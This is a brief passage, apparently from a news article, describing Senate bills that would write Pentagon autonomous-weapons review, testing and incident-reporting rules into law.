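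Senators have tried to put parts of the policy into law. Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. That bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in June.
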